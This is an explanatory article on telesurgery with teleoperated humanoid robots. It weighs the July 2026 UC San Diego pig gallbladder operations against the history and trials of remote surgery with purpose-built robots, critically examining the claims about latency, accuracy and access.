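# Remote and space surgery with humanoid robots after the July 2026 pig operations

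## What is telesurgery, and why do the researchers want humanoid robots for it?

Telesurgery is surgery in which a surgeon away from the patient controls a robot over a communication link. The surgeon can be in another building or another country while the robot moves the instruments at the operating table. Surgeons have already treated patients this way, using robots built only for surgery.

In July 2026 a team at the University of California San Diego proposed a different kind of machine, the humanoid robot. It has a head, two arms and two legs, and its makers sell it for general work. The team's surgeons controlled such robots to remove the gallbladders of two pigs, and members of the team then spoke of sending the robots to villages, ships, battlefields and space. Readers need some knowledge of keyhole surgery and of how a surgeon controls a robot to judge how far the pig operations support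 these uses.

### Keyhole surgery and the gallbladder

In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon makes a few small cuts in the belly and pushes a tube, called a trocar, through each one. Gas inflates the belly to make room. A camera goes in through one trocar and long, thin instruments through the others, and the surgeon works from the picture on a screen. Patients have less pain and recover sooner than after open surgery, according to *LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same San Diego laboratory.

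This makes the surgeon's work harder. An instrument in a trocar pivots like an oar in a rowlock, so when the hand moves left, the tip moves right. The shaft also has to keep pivoting about the point where it crosses the body wall, which engineers call the remote centre of motion. If the shaft strays from that point, it drags on the wall and can tear it. Ordinary laparoscopic instruments also have no wrist joint, which makes it hard to work around a corner.

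The da Vinci, the best-known purpose-built surgical robot, deals with both problems in hardware. Its arms hold the pivot point mechanically, and its instruments bend near the tip. A humanoid's arms are made for general use, so software has to maintain the pivot. Liang and colleagues fixed a mount to the robot's hand and had it grip an instrument that hospitals buy for human surgeons, with a wrist at the tip. Tilting the handle bends the tip through twice the angle, and small motor-driven fingers in the finger holes open and close the jaws. When the surgeon requests a tip position, the program searches for the hand position that would produce it while keeping the shaft through the pivot, and it penalises any solution that bends the handle past 45 degrees.

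The operation on the pigs was a cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder, a small pouch under the liver that stores bile. The surgeon lifts the gallbladder and clears away tissue until only a duct and an artery can be seen leading into it. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety, because clipping the wrong duct can do the patient lasting harm. The surgeon then clips and cuts the duct and artery and peels the gallbladder off the liver.

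Michael Yip, the electrical engineer who leads the robotics side of the work, explained the choice of gallbladder removal to Oitzman (2026), in *Beyond da Vinci*. The operation is common, requires fine dissection with wristed instruments, and is "what everybody in general surgery gets trained on". Surgeons therefore know what a good one looks like and can tell how the robot improves or worsens it. Other groups have chosen it for similar trials. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University taught an AI system controlling a da Vinci robot to perform the operation, according to Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025).

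### Controlling a robot from across the room, and from far away

A surgeon operates a surgical robot from a console, a station with hand controls and a display. At a da Vinci console, the surgeon guides three or four robotic arms, one of which holds a 3D camera (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*). Liang and colleagues built the San Diego console from the hand controllers of the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the da Vinci, and added foot pedals and a headset that shows depth. Pressing a pedal disconnects the hand controllers from the instruments, so the surgeon can return to a comfortable position without moving anything inside the patient.

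Teleoperation is a person's direct control of a robot, at any distance. Most robotic surgery is teleoperation within one room. The surgeon sits a few steps from the table and can scrub in and finish the operation by hand. Telesurgery is teleoperation with the surgeon somewhere else. Everyday language doesn't always distinguish the two. Ars Technica wrote that surgeons could use the da Vinci to operate "remotely", meaning through a machine, but not necessarily from far away. In telementoring, a specialist watches from afar and advises the local surgeon, who does the operating.

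Even when the surgeon's console is far away, a robot still needs a team at the bedside to place the trocars, change the instruments, give the anaesthetic and take over if something goes wrong. A surgeon in another city can't step in as one in the same room could, so somebody beside the patient has to be able to stop the robot and continue the operation.

Distance also adds to the delay between the surgeon's hand moving and the instrument moving. The robot and its computers cause some delay even when the console is next to the operating table. When a surgeon on Earth sent commands to SpaceMIRA, a small surgical robot on the International Space Station, the lag was about 800 milliseconds, according to ASME's *Robotic Surgeon Makes Rounds in Orbit*.

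### The report of 8 July 2026

On 8 July 2026, engineers and surgeons at UC San Diego reported in *Nature* that surgeons had removed the gallbladders of two live, anaesthetised pigs by teleoperating humanoid robots. Yip and the surgeon Shanglei Liu are two of the paper's senior authors. The team used the Unitree G1, a general-purpose humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and nicknamed it Surgie. Surgeons controlled all of its movements from a console beside the operating table, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*.

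### Why a humanoid?

Liang and colleagues begin their case for a humanoid by observing that robotic surgery has stayed in large, well-funded hospitals. The machines are expensive, bulky, and slow to set up, and they require specially trained staff and often a special room. Researchers who want to help patients elsewhere have mostly worked on the connection, through telementoring, full telesurgery, and software that reduces the effects of delay. Liang and colleagues argue that this leaves an earlier problem unsolved. A specialist in a city can operate on a patient in a village only if the village has a robot, so a better connection does not help a clinic that cannot house a da Vinci.

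A humanoid might get around this because hospitals build their rooms and tools for people, and it is roughly the same shape. It can stand where an assistant would stand and hold instruments that the hospital already knows how to buy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, citing the saying about the jack of all trades who is master of none. The argument for humanoids is reasonable, but it only concerns getting a robot into the building. It doesn't address the delay on the link. In the researchers' own tests, people moved rubber rings between pegs on a training board, which helps show how well the robot handles instruments but reveals hardly anything about whether a rural clinic could run one.

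A year earlier, Yip had argued for humanoids in a perspective article in *Science Robotics*, mainly because of staff, money and data rather than distance. UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now* summarises the argument. Hospitals are short of skilled people, and operations get cancelled. Buying a separate special-purpose robot for every task makes no financial sense. An AI system that could do surgery would need far more training data than anyone can afford to collect on today's surgical robots, but a robot with arms and hands could draw on what industrial humanoids are already learning. Yip suggested starting with modest jobs, such as holding an ultrasound probe or a camera, or passing instruments to the surgeon, all in an ordinary hospital with the surgeon in the room.

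The team often talks about "access", which covers two separate hopes. The first is that robots will make up for missing staff in hospitals that already have surgeons, and the second is that surgeons will be able to operate remotely on patients who have no surgeon nearby. Progress on the first would not necessarily help with the second.

### What the researchers said the robots are for

Yip emphasized the second hope when the pig operations became public. In UC San Diego's release, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, he said that one could imagine the robots "in remote communities where staffing is challenging". He also named "austere environments like search and rescue scenarios", where many people need field medicine within a short time. He said both "remotely operated and autonomous" humanoids could bring critical surgery to patients who would otherwise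 go without.

Liu said in the same release that the robot costs much less than a specialised system and takes up a fraction of the space, which makes it "easy to deploy" in rural areas, on the battlefield and even in space. Two days later, in ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), he suggested using it "on a ship, in a village somewhere, in a smaller operating environment" outside the major cities. Cockerill also reports his suggestion of using the robots in space, explaining that they take up little room and are easy to transport.

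Those grounds matter because a robot's size and price affect whether it could get to a ship or a spacecraft. Whether a surgeon could then operate through it depends on the connection and on who is at the operating table, and the places on Liu's list differ enormously in both. A rural clinic may have a good cable connection and a nurse anaesthetist, while a spacecraft has a small crew and, as it travels further out, a signal delay that no engineering can remove. "Easy to deploy" is also a forecast, since the team ran both operations in a fully equipped surgical training centre, with engineers on hand to set up and recalibrate the robots.

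Yip's longer-term aim is closer to what his 2025 article describes. He told the university that one goal is an "autonomous surgical assistant", which, according to the release, would fetch tools and clean the operating room between patients. Such an assistant might one day make up for some of the staff missing from a remote bedside team. The pig operations did not test this, because people controlled the robots throughout.

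### The paper and the publicity

The *Nature* paper claims much less than this. Its central claim is that a surgeon can complete a standard gallbladder removal in a living animal through a general-purpose humanoid robot. It adds that such robots may widen access to robotic surgery, because they cost less and take up less space, and might extend it beyond the traditional operating room. The robots must first become ready for clinical use, and the paper lists the remaining obstacles. The proposals for space and the battlefield come from the release and the interviews.

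The two senior authors do not quite agree about precision. Liu said in the release that an operation by a teleoperated humanoid is "just as precise" as one by a teleoperated surgical robot. Yip told Oitzman that the humanoid "will not be as accurate as a da Vinci robot", though it was accurate enough to finish the job. Yip's statement is safer to rely on, because surgeons in the study made fewer errors with a da Vinci than with the humanoid on a standard training exercise.

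The university's release also describes the two operations more simply than the paper does. According to the release, a robot and a human assistant did one operation, and two robots working side by side did the other. According to the paper, a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both, and the second robot held the camera and tissue only briefly during the first. Cockerill correctly reported that the second robot joined only briefly, while several other outlets repeated the release. Accounts also differ on who sat at the console. The release names Liu, but Cockerill names Ryan Broderick, another of the surgeons, and one of the university's photographs shows Broderick at the controls.

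Some headlines claimed far more than the team had. Fox News' *Humanoid robot surgeons perform first-ever remote surgery, raising AI privacy concerns* is misleading about both "remote" and "first-ever". The surgeon was next to the table, and the same article mentions a London surgeon who had already used a purpose-built robot to remove a patient's prostate cancer from 1,500 miles away. The New York Sun's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* is false, because surgeons made the cuts, placed the trocars, assisted at the bedside and worked the controls.

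Nobody in this study operated over a distance. The surgeons had the robot in view and help within reach, and Broderick told Cockerill that even so there was "some notable latency". The console already sends commands to the robot as messages over a computer network, and a longer network could in principle carry the same messages. The university's release says the engineers are reducing the delay "as the team explores longer-distance operations to remote communities", but gives no distance, date or result for that work.

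## What did the humanoid robots do in the pig operations?

In both operations, a humanoid robot held two instruments inside the pig and moved them as a surgeon directed from the console. People did the rest, including clipping the duct and artery. These details come from *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*.

Liu told Cockerill that the project went from conception to live surgery in nine months, while the first surgical robots took decades to get that far. The comparison makes the project look slightly more impressive than it was, because the team could buy or borrow most of the parts. The hand controllers came from the da Vinci, the robot from Unitree's catalogue and the instruments from a surgical supply company. The team mainly contributed the mounts and the control software. Liang (2025) released the software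 in *Laparoscopic Humanoid Code* for other laboratories to inspect.

The G1 had already done some medical work. In *Humanoids in Hospitals*, Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025) used one for simulated tasks such as squeezing a ventilation bag. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, February 2026) described an operation on a cadaver in which a teleoperated G1 held the endoscope. The San Diego study was the first to use a humanoid for surgery on a living animal.

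### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

The console has one hand controller for each instrument and a headset that shows video from a two-lens camera inside the pig. The controllers measure how the surgeon's hands move and turn, and the computer converts each movement into a command for the instrument's tip to move in proportion.

The robot has no direct way to move that tip, because its ArtiSential forceps, from the company LivsMed, contain no motors and bend only when somebody tilts the handle. The program therefore works backwards from the tip to the robot's wrist:

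1. It takes the position and direction that the surgeon wants for the tip.
2. It tries a position for the handle and calculates where the tip would end up, assuming that the shaft passes through the trocar.
3. It scores the result by how far the tip would be from the requested place, how far it would point in the wrong direction, and how far the handle would bend past 45 degrees. It then adjusts the handle position until the score is as low as it can get.
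4. It adds the fixed offset between the handle and the robot's wrist, and works out which joint angles would bring the wrist there.

The instrument's mechanism limits the handle's bend to 45 degrees, but the tip bends twice as far, so the surgeon can still turn it through a right angle. A full cycle of the control loop takes about 24 milliseconds.

### Keeping the instrument on its pivot

The calculation in step 2 requires the position of each trocar. With a da Vinci, the bedside team lines up each arm's pivot with its trocar before the operation. For the G1, the team attached small boards printed with ArUco markers (black-and-white square patterns) to the trocars. A camera in the robot's head detects the markers, and the software calculates each trocar's position from them.

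The program then predicts the position of the tip with a simple lever relation:

tip = handle + (l1/l0) × (trocar − handle)

Here "handle" is the joint where the handle meets the shaft, l0 is the distance from that joint to the trocar, and l1 is the length of the shaft from the joint to the tip. The tip lies on the straight line from the joint through the trocar, at a distance l1 from the joint.

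If a 30 cm shaft has 10 cm outside the body and 20 cm inside, the ratio l1/l0 is 3, and the tip's position is three times the trocar's position minus twice the handle's. If the robot's wrist moves the handle 1 mm too far left, the tip goes 2 mm too far right. If the camera's estimate of the trocar's position is off by 1 mm, the program's estimate of the tip's position is off by 3 mm. The program also steers the shaft towards a point beside the real hole, which pushes the shaft against the body wall. The errors grow as the instrument goes deeper. With 6 cm of the shaft outside, a 1 mm error at the wrist becomes 4 mm at the tip.

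Errors in the shaft's angle matter even more, according to Liang and colleagues. If the angle differs by one degree from the program's estimate, a tip 20 cm beyond the trocar is about 3.5 mm out of place.

In a living animal the trocar also moves, because breathing shifts the body wall. The robot's base also drifted slightly as it stood at the table. The software smoothed its estimates of the trocar positions over time so that a sudden change in an estimate would not jerk the instrument. When the drift became large, the team stopped and recalibrated the robot.

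### Delay, accuracy and reach

Before the operations, the researchers filmed the operator's hand and the robot at 120 frames a second and measured a delay of about 156 milliseconds between the hand's movement and the tool's. They cite earlier studies that put the desirable limit for surgical robots at 150 milliseconds, so the humanoid slightly exceeded it even with the console in the same room. A long-distance link would add to the delay. The control loop accounts for only 24 of the 156 milliseconds, and most of the rest is presumably spent passing messages and getting the arms to move. The measurement also leaves out the time the picture takes to travel from the camera to the headset, so the delay the surgeon sees is a little longer.

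To measure accuracy, the researchers fixed a reflective marker to the tip of an instrument, commanded the tip to trace lines and circles three times each, and tracked it with motion-capture cameras. On straight lines, the tip strayed by an average of 1.30 mm, calculated as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. That looks close to the accuracy of surgical robots in hospitals, which is about 1 mm.

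The 1.30 mm figure makes the tip's movement look closer to the programmed path than it was. The researchers compared each path with the straight line that fitted it best, because aligning the cameras with the robot would have introduced other errors. A straight path in the wrong place would still have scored well. The tip also covered only about 94 mm of the programmed 100 mm, and the figure does not include that shortfall.

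The circles came out much worse. The tip strayed from the intended 40 mm radius by 10.4 mm on average, or about a quarter. The paths stayed flat to within 1.23 mm, so the main fault was in the shape of the curve. Liang and colleagues mostly blame their model of the instrument, which they based on hand measurements because the manufacturer does not publish the dimensions.

A surgeon can still operate with an instrument like this by watching the tip and continually correcting it. If the tip stops short of the tissue, the surgeon moves it a little further. Most movements in a dissection are also much smaller than an 80 mm circle. But the corrections take effort, and a slow connection would make them harder by delaying the picture.

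Reach was the other weakness. Unitree lists the G1 as 1.32 metres tall and about 35 kilograms, which is shorter and heavier than the 5 feet (1.52 metres) and 60 pounds (27 kilograms) in the university's release. Yip told Oitzman that the short arms were probably the major limitation, because a surgeon working with hand-held tools has to reach over the patient and sometimes into a colleague's space. Liang and colleagues probably exaggerate the contrast with a human when they give the robot's arm span as about 450 mm, against 1.6 to 1.8 metres for an adult. Unitree lists an "arm span" of 0.45 metres, but it gives the same figure for the width of the standing robot, so the arm span figure is more likely the length of one arm.

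The researchers also calculated how much space an instrument could reach from different trocar positions. A da Vinci Research Kit can reach a cone-shaped region of 5,985 cubic centimetres. The G1 came close to that from some positions but fell well short from others, particularly when the trocar was near its chest. The researchers concluded that surgeons would have to adapt the standard trocar layout to the robot.

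*Humanoids for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2026), a later set of calculations, reports that the G1 could reach between 70 and 84 per cent of the space that each port serves in a gallbladder removal when its standing position was chosen by rule of thumb. Choosing the best standing position and tool mount raised this to between 88 and 91 per cent. For a stomach operation, the same improvements brought it only to between 68 and 78 per cent, so gallbladder removal suits this robot fairly well.

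### Rings and pegs on a training board

The researchers then compared the humanoid with da Vinci systems and hand-held instruments in two exercises. The participants practised for about five minutes on each system and used the three in random order.

In the easier exercise, 12 novices and six surgeons moved rubber rings between pegs, passing each ring from one instrument to the other. The researchers gave penalty points for mistakes, from two for a failed pick-up to five for a dropped ring. In the harder exercise, a standard test for keyhole surgeons, eight junior and five senior surgeons moved six objects across a board and back. The comparison robot in this exercise was the da Vinci Xi, a model that hospitals use.

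| Average result | By hand | Humanoid | da Vinci system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring transfer, 18 people: time | 64 s | 75 s | 43 s |
| Ring transfer, 18 people: penalty points | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Peg transfer, 13 surgeons: time | 878 s | 560 s | 118 s |
| Peg transfer, 5 senior surgeons: time | 450 s | 273 s | 78 s |
| Peg transfer, 13 surgeons: score out of 100 | 70 | 85 | 98 |

In the ring task, people scored about the same number of penalty points with the humanoid as with the da Vinci Research Kit, but they made a different mix of mistakes. With the humanoid, they dropped rings about four times as often and failed more often to pick them up, but they bumped into things less than half as often, perhaps because they moved more slowly. Whether the two robots score equally therefore depends on how many points a collision adds compared with a drop, and nobody has shown that these weights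 match the harm each mistake would do in a patient.

The ring study also evidently reuses the novice data from *LapSurgie*, in which Liang and colleagues tested 12 novices and two surgeons. The novices' results match to the second decimal place in both papers, though the later one includes more surgeons. Because the two papers share most of their data, the second does not confirm the first.

In the peg transfer task, the surgeons took nearly five times as long with the humanoid as with the da Vinci Xi, and made an average of 6.25 errors with the humanoid compared with 1.33 with the da Vinci. A few very slow participants pulled the averages up, so the senior surgeons' times are probably a better guide. The senior surgeons still took three and a half times as long with the humanoid.

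The scores out of 100 understate this gap. The usual formula starts at 300 points and subtracts one for every second and ten for every error. Liang and colleagues replaced it because so many attempts with the humanoid and by hand took over 300 seconds. Their scale runs from the worst result in the study to the best, and some extremely slow attempts by hand stretched it, pushing the other scores towards the top. The senior surgeons took 195 seconds longer with the humanoid than with the da Vinci Xi but scored only five points lower. Under the usual formula, their average would be about −1 with the humanoid and over 200 with the da Vinci Xi.

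The comparison with hand surgery is also limited, because the surgeons used the same kind of wristed, hand-held instruments as the robot instead of the straight ones most of them would know. *LapSurgie* describes the wristed instruments as very difficult to use without extensive training. The result is good evidence that a console and a robot make these instruments easier to handle, but it doesn't show that the humanoid would beat an experienced keyhole surgeon with familiar tools.

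The training box also made the robot's task easier because it held each instrument at its entry point. Neither breathing nor other movement shifted the entry points during the exercises, so the software's ability to follow a moving trocar mattered only once the team began to operate on animals.

### The two operations

A veterinarian anaesthetised and monitored the pigs, and staff from the university's surgical simulation centre prepared and draped them. Surgeons then made the openings and inserted four trocars, one 12 mm and three 5 mm wide, in the usual layout for a robotic gallbladder removal.

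Next, the surgeons and engineers brought the humanoid to the table and adjusted its position, instruments and range of movement until it could work through the trocars. It wore a harness in case it fell, although Liang and colleagues write that the system does not need one. The team put gloves over its arms to keep them clean, but this would not be enough for surgery on a person.

One senior surgeon did all the console work in both operations. At the bedside, a second senior surgeon or a clinical fellow moved and cleaned the camera, held tissue out of the way and adjusted the instruments. The console surgeon used the robot to clear the tissue around the duct and artery until the critical view of safety appeared. No clip applier fitted the humanoid, so the team took one of its arms out of the field, and a person clipped the duct and tied off the artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. The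 team then put the arm back in, and the console surgeon used it to peel the gallbladder off the liver.

The American College of Surgeons wrote in *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) that humanoid robots "were able to complete" the operations. That is fair if it means that nobody had to abandon the robot, but it is misleading about how the team divided the work.

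A second humanoid helped for only a short part of the first operation, which is the part shown in the university's photographs of two robots side by side at the table. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether a humanoid could replace the human assistant.

| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Active console time (min:s) | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| Start to first dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 |
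| First dissection to critical view of safety | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| Clipping, by hand | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Robot deployments | 8 | 4 |
| Major pauses (over 3 minutes) | 2 | 3 |
| Minor pauses (under 1 minute) | 7 | 4 |

The second operation went faster at every step, but some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Its four steps add up to 34:58, three minutes more than the total that Liang and colleagues give. They count the clipping in the first operation as console time, even though a person did it by hand. They also define a deployment as an episode of recalibrating or moving the robot and write that this typically took at least three minutes, which would make it a major pause. Yet they list eight deployments and only two major pauses for the first pig, so some deployments must have been quicker or taken place before the clock started.

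Active console time excludes pauses, and the paper doesn't give the total length of either operation. Liu said in the university's release that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours and that the same surgery now takes 30 minutes, but the second pig's 32 minutes of active console time isn't comparable with that figure. According to the same release, the pig operations took "much longer" than they would with existing surgical robots because the team had to keep recalibrating.

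The first operation had no major complications. In the second, some bile spilled and the surface of the liver bled where the gallbladder had been attached. The team cleared the bile by suction and stopped the bleeding with an electric current. Liang and colleagues call both problems minor. They had decided beforehand to convert to ordinary keyhole or open surgery if the animal became unstable, if the surgeon could not see or move well enough to continue safely, or if the robot could not finish. None of this happened. The clipping by hand did not count as a conversion, since the team had no robotic tool for it.

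With only two animals, it is hard to tell why the second operation was faster. The surgeon and engineers may have learned from the first, or the second pig may have been easier to operate on. The faster operation was also the one with the spill and the bleeding. The paper reports on the animals only to the end of surgery. A bile leak or an injured duct can take days to appear, so "no major complications" means none that the team noticed during surgery.

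### How well did it work?

Four members of the operating team filled in a survey afterwards and rated the system's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average. One had set up the robot, two had assisted at the bedside and one had worked at the console, so most of the detailed ratings are one person's opinion. The console surgeon gave 4 for how intuitive the controls were and 3 for how faithfully the instruments followed hand movements. Surgeons from outside the team might have given lower ratings.

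The respondents' comments explain the middling scores. Dissection was smooth when the robot stayed within its limits, but it ran out of reach and strength so often that the team had to keep repositioning it and the console surgeon had to be extra vigilant. Unitree says a G1 arm can carry at most 2 to 3 kilograms, depending on the version, and that this limit varies greatly with how far the arm is extended. The robot also overheated occasionally, and the respondents described the resulting pauses as a major limitation, which the researchers would have to address before using the system on people.

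Liang and colleagues write of "instrument fidelity seldom observed in early-stage robotic systems", but the only person who rated fidelity in their survey gave it 3 out of 5. They timed each step but did not measure how accurately the instruments moved inside the pigs. The precision was good enough to remove two gallbladders with an experienced surgeon in control. The operations don't show how it compares with a da Vinci's, because nobody used one on a pig for comparison.

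This leaves little support for Liu's statement that the humanoid is "just as precise" as a surgical robot. The best evidence for it is the ring exercise, in which the six surgeons averaged 2.6 penalty points with the humanoid and 3.8 with the research version of the da Vinci. The circle test counts against the statement, as does the peg exercise, which compared the humanoid with the da Vinci Xi that hospitals use. The five senior surgeons who did the peg exercise also rated their overall performance at 9.2 with the Xi, 6.0 with the humanoid and 3.4 by hand.

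## How far has remote surgery on patients come with purpose-built robots?

Surgeons have operated remotely on patients in other cities and countries since 2001. These operations stayed rare for about twenty years. Chinese teams have since made them much more common, and in January 2026 one of those teams published the first randomised trial.

### New York to Strasbourg, 2001

On 7 September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. They used the Zeus, a robot from the Californian company Computer Motion that had two arms for instruments and a third for the camera. The operation took 54 minutes (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002, *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery*). The patient went home after 48 hours and returned to her normal activities within two weeks.

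The surgeons had planned to work from a large American hospital, but most hospitals lacked the right kind of connection, so they put the console in a telecommunications company's office in Manhattan. France Telecom reserved capacity for them on a fibre-optic network, with an identical line as backup. The signal's round trip was more than 14,000 km, though some later accounts instead give the straight-line distance between the two cities, about 6,200 km.

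The delay between the surgeons in New York and the robot across the Atlantic held steady at 155 milliseconds. Marescaux and colleagues define it as the time from the surgeon's hand movement until the robot moves and the picture reaches the surgeon's screen. The San Diego humanoid was no faster, taking 156 milliseconds just to move its tool with the console in the same room.

The two teams also divided the work in much the same way. The Strasbourg team inflated the belly, placed the trocars, set up the robot's arms, exposed the tissue and applied the clips. The New York surgeons cleared the duct and artery and freed the gallbladder, which a surgeon at the bedside then removed. Two surgeons stood by near the patient, according to Science News' *Oceans apart, but surgery succeeds*.

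This was the first transatlantic operation that surgeons carried out completely with remotely controlled robots, according to Scientific American's *First Complete Trans-Atlantic Robotic Surgery*. Such robots had already assisted in some earlier transatlantic operations, so this description is more exact than that of Marescaux and colleagues, who call it the world's first long-distance operation on a human.

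The patient did not need a surgeon in New York, because she was in a specialist institute whose own surgeons had already removed 25 gallbladders with a robot. The operation proved that a good cable could carry a surgeon's movements across an ocean, but one success is very little evidence of how often such an operation would go wrong. Marescaux and colleagues wrote that remote surgery was not yet possible on ships and space stations, because only satellites connected them and the delay was too long.

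### A rural service in Ontario

A Canadian team soon tried telesurgery on patients who might benefit from it. On 28 February 2003, the surgeons began a service between a teaching hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, and a community hospital in North Bay, 400 km to the north. *Establishment of the World's First Telerobotic Remote Surgical Service* (Anvari, McKinley and Stein, 2005) describes the service's first 21 operations. Thirteen treated acid reflux by wrapping the top of the stomach around the gullet, six removed part of the bowel, and two repaired hernias.

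The team used a Zeus again, but instead of a special cable they rented capacity on a commercial network that also served banks and government offices. The network gave the surgeon's signals priority over other traffic. The total delay was 135 to 140 milliseconds, with only 14 from the network and the rest from compressing and decompressing the video. The surgeon in Hamilton noticed the delay but adapted to it.

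North Bay already had a keyhole surgeon, who had learned some of the advanced techniques through short courses and mentoring. The local surgeon and the Hamilton surgeon shared the work, so the remote operations were as much a way to train and support a local surgeon as to replace one. The Hamilton surgeon did most of the dissection and stitching in half of the reflux operations, and the local surgeon did most of it in the other half. In the bowel operations, the Hamilton surgeon used the robot to free the bowel, and the local surgeon then cut out the diseased part through a small opening.

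The patients recovered without major complications, but the robot's gripper tore the outer layer of the bowel in two of them, both times in a part that the surgeons later removed. The signal faltered once, and the Hamilton surgeon switched to the backup line in less than a second. In the fifteenth operation, the team tried placing the robot's arms on the patient's other side, and the remote surgeon then found that the instruments seemed to move the wrong way. The local surgeon finished the operation by hand, with advice from Hamilton.

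Anvari and colleagues correctly report that they never had to convert to open surgery. But they had to abandon the remote method in the fifteenth operation, which later researchers would have counted as a failure. They also forecast that the link or the robot would fail about once in 1,000 operations, but 21 operations were too few to test this.

They described telesurgery as "now in routine use" and planned a network of eight teaching hospitals and 32 rural communities within three years. A later account, *Remote telepresence surgery*, counts 22 operations between the two hospitals, only one more than the 2005 count.

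### Why progress stalled, and what revived it

The equipment worked, but it was expensive. *The cutting edge in surgery* (Brower, 2002) put the cost of the Strasbourg operation in seven figures and suggested that it was probably the most expensive standard operation in history. Much of that was development work, which a regular service would not have to repeat. Even so, Marescaux and colleagues estimated that a robot would cost about $1 million and a dedicated line between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. CancerNetwork also cited the scarcity of fast connections and the lack of any sense of touch.

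Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy*, blame the standstill on cost, poor networks, doubts about reliability, and a lack of support from industry and investors. Money was probably the largest obstacle. The Ontario team's service did not spread even though they had shown that an ordinary commercial network could be good enough.

Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*, credit later progress to faster fibre-optic and 5G networks, surgeons with more robotic experience, and cheaper robots with built-in remote connections. Chinese companies make several of these robots, including the MicroHand S, the MP1000 and the Toumai. The Covid-19 pandemic also gave hospitals a new reason to want remote care.

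In *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* (2025), Ferreira, Sugai and colleagues searched for every published remote operation on the urinary system up to June 2024. They found six studies covering 54 patients, 53 of whom had their operations in China. None of the operations became open surgery, and the reviewers found no major complications.

The review gives a distance of about 2,580 km between surgeon and patient, but most of the operations were done over shorter distances. That figure is the midpoint of the six studies' distances and doesn't account for how many patients each study had. Two of the studies, with 44 of the 54 patients, had typical distances under 200 km. All six were case reports or small series with no comparison group, which surgeons are more likely to publish when things go well.

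### The first trials

*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase I trial, an early test of safety in a small group. Surgeons in Hefei, Hangzhou, Beijing and Harbin used Shenzhen Edge Medical's MP1000 robot to operate on 18 patients in one another's hospitals, over distances of 450 to 2,200 km. They removed the prostate in 11 patients and part of a kidney in seven.

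The surgeons completed all 18 operations remotely. Four patients had minor complications such as fever, infection or pain. A surgeon in the patient's hospital could take control from a second console at any moment, but never needed to.

The network's round-trip delay ranged from about 17 milliseconds on the shortest route to 53 on the longest. Tai and colleagues give an average of 38, but averaging their route figures over all 18 operations suggests about 25, because ten operations used the shortest route. Processing the video added about 20 milliseconds and displaying it another 20, regardless of distance.

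The phase I trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the patients would have done better with a surgeon in the room. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) set out to answer that question with what they describe as the first randomised trial of telesurgery, published in the *BMJ* as *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*.

The researchers screened 381 people with prostate cancer or a kidney tumour and randomly assigned 72 to remote or local surgery, 36 to each. Surgeons used the MP1000 for both groups. Nine patients then withdrew, leaving 32 remote and 31 local operations between December 2023 and April 2024. Dedicated lines linked Beijing with Hefei, Hangzhou, Harbin and Urumqi, between 1,000 and 2,800 km away. The average round-trip network delay was 20.1 milliseconds on the fastest route and 47.5 on the slowest.

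An operation counted as a success if it met four conditions:

- The surgeons carried out the planned steps.
- They did not obviously injure a large blood vessel or a neighbouring organ.
- They did not convert, whether from remote to local control or from robotic to ordinary keyhole or open surgery.
- No fault in the system forced them to postpone the operation.

### What "non-inferior" means here

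Wang and colleagues designed a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse than the old method a new one could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the results rule out anything worse. This makes sense for telesurgery because nobody expects a surgeon to operate better from 1,000 km away. The hoped-for benefit is that the patient can have the operation at all, or have it close to home.

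The researchers set this margin at ten percentage points. If 98 per cent of local operations succeeded, remote surgery would pass if its true success rate was above 88 per cent. They then estimated the difference between the two success rates, allowing for differences between surgeons.

The estimated difference was 0.02 in favour of remote surgery, with a 95% credible interval from −0.03 to 0.15. Under the statistical model used, there is a 95% probability that remote surgery's true result lies between three points worse and 15 points better. The whole interval is above −0.1, so remote surgery passed. The interval also includes zero, so the result doesn't show that remote surgery is more reliable.

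| | Remote | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Operations carried out | 32 | 31 |
| Successes among patients treated as planned | 32 of 32 | 30 of 31 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135 min |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Patients with tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 3% | 16% |
| More serious complications | 1 | 0 |
| Surgeon's workload score (lower is easier) | 29 | 48 |

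The single failure in the local group happened because equipment crushed a cable before the patient was ready for the anaesthetic. The operation took place three days later. The complication in the remote group was a heart attack, which the researchers did not attribute directly to the surgery.

### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial is much better evidence than anything before it because patients were assigned to remote surgery at random. But it is small. Even if one in eleven remote operations really failed, a run of 32 successes would happen about one time in twenty. The main analysis counts 36 successes out of 36 in the remote group, but four of those patients withdrew and their missing results were filled in statistically, which is a standard method but adds no new evidence.

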